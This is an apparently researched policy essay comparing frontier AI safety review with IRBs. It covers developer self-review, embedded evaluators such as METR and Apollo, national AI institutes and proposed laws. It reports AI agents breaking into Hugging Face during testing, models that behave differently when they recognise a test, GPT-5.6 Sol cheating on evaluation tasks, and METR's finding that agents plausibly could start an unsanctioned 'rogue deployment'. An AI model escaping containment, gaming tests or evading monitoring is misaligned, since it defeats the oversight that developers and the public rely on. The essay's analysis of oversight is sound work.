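### Where the comparison with an IRB fails

Katz and colleagues wanted the standard for research on people to be set centrally and applied by local committees. IRBs all apply the same Common Rule, but each AI developer writes the standard that its own staff apply.

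An IRB also has a veto that the hospital's managers cannot override, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations to people who may reject them.

Nobody can measure consistency between developers as Gale and colleagues did between English committees, because those committees read identical protocols, while each developer reviews its own models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. If one company releases a model and the other holds one back, the reason may be differences in the models, the thresholds or the reviewers.

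The largest difference is probably that the reviewer's employer sells the product. A hospital that loses one trial still has patients to treat, but a developer that cannot release its models has little else to sell. Anthropic was also preparing to offer its shares to the public in November 2026. McCandlish presumably has a large stake in the company whose risks he oversees, and a stake like that would keep an IRB member from voting.

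In some ways a developer's reviewers have more in common with an institutional biosafety committee, because the danger can begin in the laboratory and reach people outside it.

The incidents of 2026 are the main evidence against leaving review to the developer. In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A review timed to the release decision comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during testing.

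### What insiders can see

Defenders of internal review can reply that outsiders would have known even less. A developer's staff can examine unreleased models, their training data and logs of their behavior, and can ask the colleague who built a system why it behaves oddly.

Unreleased models matter because they may be well ahead of the public ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that finished training at Anthropic between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump, but that with the internal models included, "you cannot tell that story".

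Logs matter because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, warns that the company is losing the ability to evaluate models "in contexts where they believe they are not being watched". A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently during ordinary work, such as writing code for the company. Only someone with access to the company's logs can check what it did during that work.

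Training data can also reveal whether a model scores well on tests of good behaviour because it was trained to do well on those tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers this hard to tell from the results that companies report. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity.

All of this shows that a reviewer needs access, but it does not show that the reviewer has to be on the payroll.

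### Two companies test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of the models' usual external safeguards, which would have interfered with the tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models behaved as well as its own or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially about how readily they helped with misuse. Models from both companies were somewhat sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

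OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, and at recognising what they did not know. They were worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training. They did especially well on some tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people using it, and especially badly on others.

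The exercise showed that rivals can examine each other's models without much trouble. It gave little evidence of whether they would agree, since testing that would require both companies to judge the same model by the same standard without seeing each other's answer. Neither was asked to decide whether the other's model should be on sale. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish findings about its own models, which may have encouraged politeness. Because the models were already public, the exercise did not test the main advantage of inside review.

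### Whether Anthropic's progress had doubled

A better test came in 2026, when METR and Anthropic both estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, found no sustained doubling of that pace attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. It saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff surveys, and carried out about 15 interviews. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true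 figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

These findings can both be true because the two organisations measured different things. METR's factor of two covers acceleration from every cause, while the system card's finding covers only the acceleration produced by AI. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling the speed of progress is a 100% increase, so AI alone would have increased it by about 80%, to 1.8 times the earlier speed. On METR's central figures, the system card could therefore be correct that AI had not caused a doubling. At the top of METR's range, AI alone would have much more than doubled the speed.

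The two estimates also cover different models. The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times on Anthropic's index of test scores. METR got 1.9 on the same index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and says its figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference of 0.2 is small compared with the width of the confidence interval.

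Neither figure measures research progress as a whole. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving unusually fast. METR also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model guessed that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR sensibly considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

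METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. This is closer to sending one protocol to two committees, because both organisations judged the same models from the same private document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

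Brinsa reports that the gap was narrow. The private report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The two reviewers agreed on the verdict but wanted different wording, as many IRBs do.

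The wording still matters if crossing a threshold triggers new precautions. Anthropic chose the more reassuring phrase for the public, and ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". One example can't establish that inside reviewers generally lean towards reassurance, but an outsider who sees the private figures can at least notice when they do. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found the argument in the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report inadequately supported and expected the company to change the public version.

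METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk was low is not fully independent evidence. Anthropic supplied nearly all of the data, withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and assigned two of its own researchers to help METR interpret what it shared. The SUPPORT trial's boards were in a similar position, because they all read the same account of the risks from the investigators. Even with its access to Anthropic's data, METR revised several times during the study its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down, and much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

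### The first outsiders inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. The idea is to combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's independence, and it developed quickly during 2026.

In June, METR still tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mainly from outside the company. OpenAI let METR use a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and states that OpenAI's communications and legal team required "review and approval" of what METR published (METR, 2026).

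From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. According to Reuters, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they were escorted and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found several flaws that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither nonprofit had verified the fixes.

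This is good evidence that outsiders can find problems a developer's own staff have missed, and the evaluators needed the internal code to do it. The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

OpenAI also let three investigators spend six days on its premises studying its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. But the short visit limited the value of this access, because there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered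 less reliable than human researchers.

### The pledges and the terms that followed

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give them employee-like access too. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could keep that pledge with a much weaker arrangement than the one Amodei and Altman had described.

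Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to speak to METR as they would to colleagues.

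Only METR has these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice.
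- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error), and plans a further test of its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI watch its training runs and correct faults.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions. These terms appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

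The table compares the main arrangements.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | A broad summary that OpenAI could redact, without disclosing the redactions |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and about 15 interviews | A report from which Anthropic could remove anything not public, though METR could say that it had |
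| METR at Anthropic, from October | Close to that of the company's risk assessment teams | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models and data, and staff whom OpenAI chooses | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it can explain |

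### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Critics of OpenAI's agreements mainly object to the terms of assessors' access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which of its staff they may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these terms come from announcements by OpenAI and its assessors.

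Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners, but he concludes that the assessments don't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

The critics seem to be right about the pledge. OpenAI promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, whereas an employee does not normally have to ask which colleagues she may talk to. OpenAI could argue that this is a first phase and that a narrow question does not require access to everything. That is reasonable for Transluce, which is looking at one set of tests. It is less convincing for Apollo, which has to judge whether models have tried to undermine the company during internal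 use and may not be allowed to talk to the employee who knows most about that.

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on publication. Apollo's right to publish unfavourable findings is much better than SecureBio's position at Anthropic, so Anthropic looks more generous partly because people compare OpenAI's agreements with Anthropic's best one.

Apollo also cannot publish anything based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects the company from gossip, but much of the valuable information from inside access starts as something like gossip. The commercial IRB whose chair got a call warning him about an investigator could never have formally confirmed the warning. METR's October proposal asked for private interviews with staff, which would help people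 who are willing to talk but worry about what their managers will think.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, so it does not depend on fees as a commercial IRB does. Developers do give it access to models and free tokens (the units in which companies charge for using a model), which it also uses for its research. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. It still depends on developers inviting it back, because it exists to study frontier models and would have much less to study if a company stopped inviting it.

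Other evaluators have more ordinary conflicts of interest. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is to evaluate Anthropic's models. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

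Personal ties are harder to avoid because the field is small. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and it disclosed that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Six people who spend months in Anthropic's offices will make more friends there. Members of local IRBs have the same problem when they judge an investigator they like.

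### What the public can check

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the company's research speed. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and point out which of them depended on the missing material, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, increasing the risk that worries METR. The second reason is serious, and few research hospitals could offer anything like it. But the redactions also protect the company's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much of the removed text was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

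Cotra had argued in September, before the report appeared, that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature. Financial auditors check accounts against agreed rules, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to check. She thinks the field cannot develop standards while it relies on judgments based on evidence nobody else can see. IRBs have a milder version of this problem because they do not publish most of their decisions.

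One way around this would be to show the full report to someone who can keep it confidential and does not work for a competitor. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it. Anthropic has compared METR's role to the inspectors whom bank regulators place permanently in the largest banks. But those inspectors report to a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

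## AI review by government institutes and other shared bodies

Most public bodies that test AI models do so with the developer's agreement and lack a bank inspector's legal powers, so their position is closer to METR's than to a regulator's. They have the advantage of seeing models from several companies, and some also have classified information that no company has.

### What three public bodies can do

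Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science and technology ministry. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of them formerly at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and it advertises "priority access to top models". AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it tests the most powerful models before release, and that the government planned to give it another £120 million in the October budget. The institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model or block its release, so it relies on companies' cooperation. On November 30 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

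The US body is much smaller, although most leading developers are American. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It is part of the Commerce Department and was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

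The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to test it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the office's approval to release a model.

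| Body | Resources | Access before release | Power over a model | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, with £120 million more from the 2026 budget | By agreement with developers | None | Evaluations and research |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | $10 million a year | By agreement with developers | None | Nothing recent |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them on other work | No general right to test first | Can require a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Mainly guidance and a code of practice |

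### One cyber test for several developers

A shared body can put different companies' models through the same test. The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where a federal agency drives cars into walls, measures what happens to the dummies and publishes the results. Buyers can compare two cars because both went through the same crash test.

Britain's AI Security Institute did something similar in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

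Nobody could have measured the gap between open and closed models from the companies' own reports. A tester needs scores for the new open model and a series of older closed models on the same tasks, to find which closed models the open one matches. If each company had chosen its own tasks, the scores would not have been comparable.

The finding helps people judge how much a closed model's safeguards achieve. If a closed model can break into company networks, its developer can make it refuse such requests. On these figures, though, people may be able to download a model with similar skills about half a year later and remove any safeguards it has. The result covers only cyber skills, and models with similar scores may differ in how dangerous they are in practice.

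The institute also had an advantage with the open models, since it could download them without asking anyone. But it could do so only after their release, when it was too late to stop others from downloading them.

### One model, three scores

METR, a non-government body, also does shared review. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report on the risk of catastrophe. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

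METR's scores may not be consistent, even though it measures many companies' models by the same method. In June, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was 11.3 hours under the strictest count, 71 hours under an intermediate one, and more than 270 hours under the most lenient.

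An invented example shows how one set of results can produce such different answers. Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task 20 times. It succeeds six times without cheating, fails six times without cheating, and cheats eight times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so ten hours is beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure and within it if cheating counts as success.

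Both counts have some merit. An employer who wants the task done would call cheating a failure. Someone worried about hacking might be more impressed by a model that gets around the scoring system, because an attacker would want that skill.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, says evaluators used to check only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the correct flight, and could miss a huge mistake it made on the way. He says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Two competent institutes could therefore score the same agent differently if one reviews every step and the other only the result.

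Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the strictest way of counting cheating but covered under the other two. A single body could consistently apply one counting rule to every developer, but its choice of rule would still determine whether the model needed the safeguards. The choice would also affect developers unequally, because it would change the measured horizon more for models that cheat often than for those that seldom do.

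METR does not consider its June figures robust. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three figures are far above that. It also warns that its limited capacity may lead it to measure some models late or skip them, which would make its measurements less useful as a common yardstick for the latest models.

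### When several institutes tested the same models

National institutes have compared their methods in a series of joint exercises. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, in which the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested the general knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its performance in several languages and how often it made things up about a text it was given.

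Singapore's institute led a larger exercise the following year. The institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered five areas, among them privacy, violent crime and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the kind of harm. The results also depended on who scored the answers, because an AI model's scores did not always match those of human reviewers.

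A third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission also took part. The participants were more interested in how to run the tests than in the scores, because nobody had much experience testing agents.

An agent's score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent try has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. If one institute allowed ten tries and another allowed one, both would report accurate results, but readers might think they had tested different models. The tools and computing power available to the agent have similar effects.

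These exercises resemble the Shared Ethical Debates that England runs for its research ethics committees, except that the institutes did not have to reach a verdict on whether a model should go on sale. The exercises therefore produced no equivalent of the nine-to-three split over the neonatal trial. They show why two institutes' measurements may differ, but nobody has yet shown how often two institutes would disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release.

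A better test would give several institutes the same unreleased model and the same question about its release, and keep them from seeing each other's answers. It would take some of the developer's time, and the institutes might dislike the result.

### One standard, secret knowledge and no product to sell

Supporters of shared review often start by calling for a single standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US law, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have federal agencies write a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would follow the example of nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels that local biosafety committees already apply.

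A common scale would remove one cause of disagreement, the different thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic have set for models that speed up AI research. But biosafety levels work partly because scientists know a lot about how particular germs spread. Researchers agree less about how to measure whether a model might escape human control, and the experts who rated student biology projects differed widely even when they had federal guidance. An official scale could still help, because reviewers would be arguing about the same definitions.

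Government reviewers may also have classified knowledge of biological weapons, which a reviewer may need to judge whether a model's advice on making one would work. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk reports. An aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggests that tests for biological or nuclear weapons may need national security experts, while third parties may be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators.

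That division seems sensible. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, raised with the Associated Press the question of what role government testing has left if companies hire their own evaluators. Under this division, the government could concentrate on the risks that only it can assess.

However, if a classified test finds a model dangerous, the developer's own staff may not be allowed to know exactly why, and outside scientists can't check whether the test was sound. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this complaint about the National Security Agency (NSA), which has a leading role in both setting and applying a secret standard under a June order. The federation suggests that federally funded research centres with cleared staff, which take no money from developers, should assess models first. The agencies would still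 make the final decision.

A government reviewer's third attraction is that it does not sell AI models, so it has no launch date to meet and no shares that will fall if it finds a problem. But governments are not neutral about AI. The British budget that gave the institute more money also put another £140 million into a unit that backs British AI companies, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The US government wants American developers to stay ahead of China's. Katz and colleagues' objection to putting a national board inside the health department applies here too.

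### Time, access, staff and politics

The June order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. That is about 21 working days, just over the 20 that evaluators often need and far more than the four SecureBio had with Astra. A longer window would allow more thorough tests but delay the release further.

Both companies and the Trump administration dislike delay. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the June order, promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

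If, based on the British cyber figures, open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, a month's delay for review uses up roughly a seventh to a quarter of that lead. Anyone who thinks the lead protects the public has some reason to worry about the delay. But the company can keep working on its next model during the review, and the government can run some of its tests alongside the company's. The delay also matters little if the tests find a problem that would have forced the company to withdraw the model.

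For some risks, limited access is a bigger problem than limited time. A government tester that receives only a finished model cannot see the internal evidence that embedded evaluators can. A government could also embed staff in the companies, as the proposal for a common hazard scale recommends, but it would need the companies' consent or a law.

An institute also needs people who could earn much more at the companies it tests. Many of them will have worked there, as some of the British institute's senior staff did, and may hope to go back. The extra £120 million should help with salaries and computing power. The US centre has an eighth of the British budget and no permanent head, so it can hardly test every important model from the American developers. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests at least one company prefers a competent government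 tester to a weak one.

Political pressure may harm the centre more than low pay does. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings the industry doesn't like. Others reply that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, since a well-funded centre can still withhold its findings.

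The president has made American leadership in AI a clear priority. In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes its task as making sure that America "continues to lead the World". An official who reports that a leading American model is unsafe might not be seen as helping with that task.

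Britain's institute also sits inside a ministry, but it publishes more. In late November it warned in a public letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter is some evidence that the institute can say unwelcome things about the industry. It is weaker evidence of independence from the government, because the Prime Minister had asked for the letter to be published and used it to argue for an international agreement. A finding that embarrassed him would be better evidence of that independence.

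### Who reviews and who can stop a release

An IRB can refuse the studies it reviews. Most of the legal designs for AI review assign review and refusal to different bodies, and some give nobody the power to refuse.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It is a reduced version of a draft he rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking skills and set the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share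 it with other trusted partners. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence or permit.

The government can evidently stop a model in other ways. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes how the US government caused two of America's most capable models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. They seem to have been Anthropic's, since CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that month. A voluntary scheme looks less voluntary to a company that has just been through this. The scheme also leaves the company without the protections of a proper procedure, such as a published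 standard or a right to reply.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on November 10 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA a covered model before first releasing it or after substantially changing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to release the model.

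However, the developer could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline, whereas a late IRB review holds up the study. The rule protects companies from an agency that never answers, but an agency with too few reviewers would end up approving models by default. A developer that changed its models often could fill the NSA's queue without meaning to.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in June, relies on independent auditors and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its strongest provision, an emergency order that the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports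 that after the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the bill and pressed for a committee session on it in September.

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, periodically assess each developer and its models, and report within 72 hours any imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Only a federal judge could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request.

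A judge has no product to sell and does not answer to the president, which is an attraction after the events of June. But a judge will probably be slower than a minister, and Anthropic has an interest in making its own models hard to suspend. Developers could also pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But if developers could choose among the registered firms, they could still do the equivalent of board shopping. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

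Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 7 gives the federal government a larger role. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards, and the government and outside experts would test models continuously. MeriTalk reports that independent auditors would also check a developer's compliance before release, and that developers would have to give testers the access they need. The framework has no bill text yet. Cantwell's aide said negotiations would settle how to enforce it, possibly with civil or criminal penalties, so it is unclear who could stop a release.

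State law leaves more to the developer. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and has government bodies help check their claims. As passed, it does not let the state block a release. Its defenders see it as a way to gather evidence for stricter rules later, which is reasonable as long as no disaster happens before those rules are in place. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

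| Design | Who reviews | Who can stop a release | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself | In force |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The government, if the NSA finishes in time | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | In the House, under revision |
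| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge | Shown to lawmakers in October |
| Cantwell's framework | Government, outside testers and auditors | Undecided | Principles only |
| California's SB 53 | Developer, with some government checks | Nobody | In force |
| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission, mainly by restriction or recall | Enforceable since August |

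Any federal bill in the table that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, while Trump keeps his veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

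### Whether national institutes should rely on each other

A developer usually sells its model in many countries, much as a sponsor runs a trial at many hospitals. If ten national institutes each want to test the model, the developer has to answer ten sets of questions and trust ten groups of officials with its secrets. The institutes would also compete for the same few experts. A reliance agreement like those between hospitals would let one institute test the model for the others.

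On November 30, Burnham said that he was opening up the British institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. The institute is also to publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. Without Britain's help, most governments would realistically have no tests at all, because a small country can't afford 100 specialists and a developer has little reason to give its unreleased models to an institute in every country where it has customers.

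The hospital comparison is misleading in one respect, though, which strengthens the case for more testing. A local IRB's correction usually stayed at its own hospital, but a developer that fixes a flaw found in London will probably release the corrected model in Tokyo and Nairobi as well. Everybody would then benefit from a single discovery without the institutes having to agree.

However, the institutes will probably share some blind spots. They read the same research, often run the same public tests and depend on the same company for information. If they use a common method, their results will be easier to compare, but they will be more likely to miss the same things. A second institute's testing is therefore most useful when it differs from the first's.

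Countries also differ in their languages, their laws, and the weaknesses of their power grids and hospitals. Safeguards that work in English may fail in Telugu, and an institute in India is more likely to notice. An institute could send some of this local context to a lead tester, such as translated prompts or a description of local systems, but it would be less willing to send a list of the grid's weaknesses. The NSA will not share its classified tests with most countries either, so governments that keep secrets from each other will inevitably duplicate some work.

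Getting countries to trust each other's tests could be harder than arranging the tests. French ministers may reasonably ask whether a British institute would publish a finding that annoyed the British government, or an American company that the government hoped would invest in Britain. They would have more reason to ask this about a US centre that no longer publishes its research. A country relying on another's tests would want to see the full results, including how the tester counted cheating, not just the conclusion.

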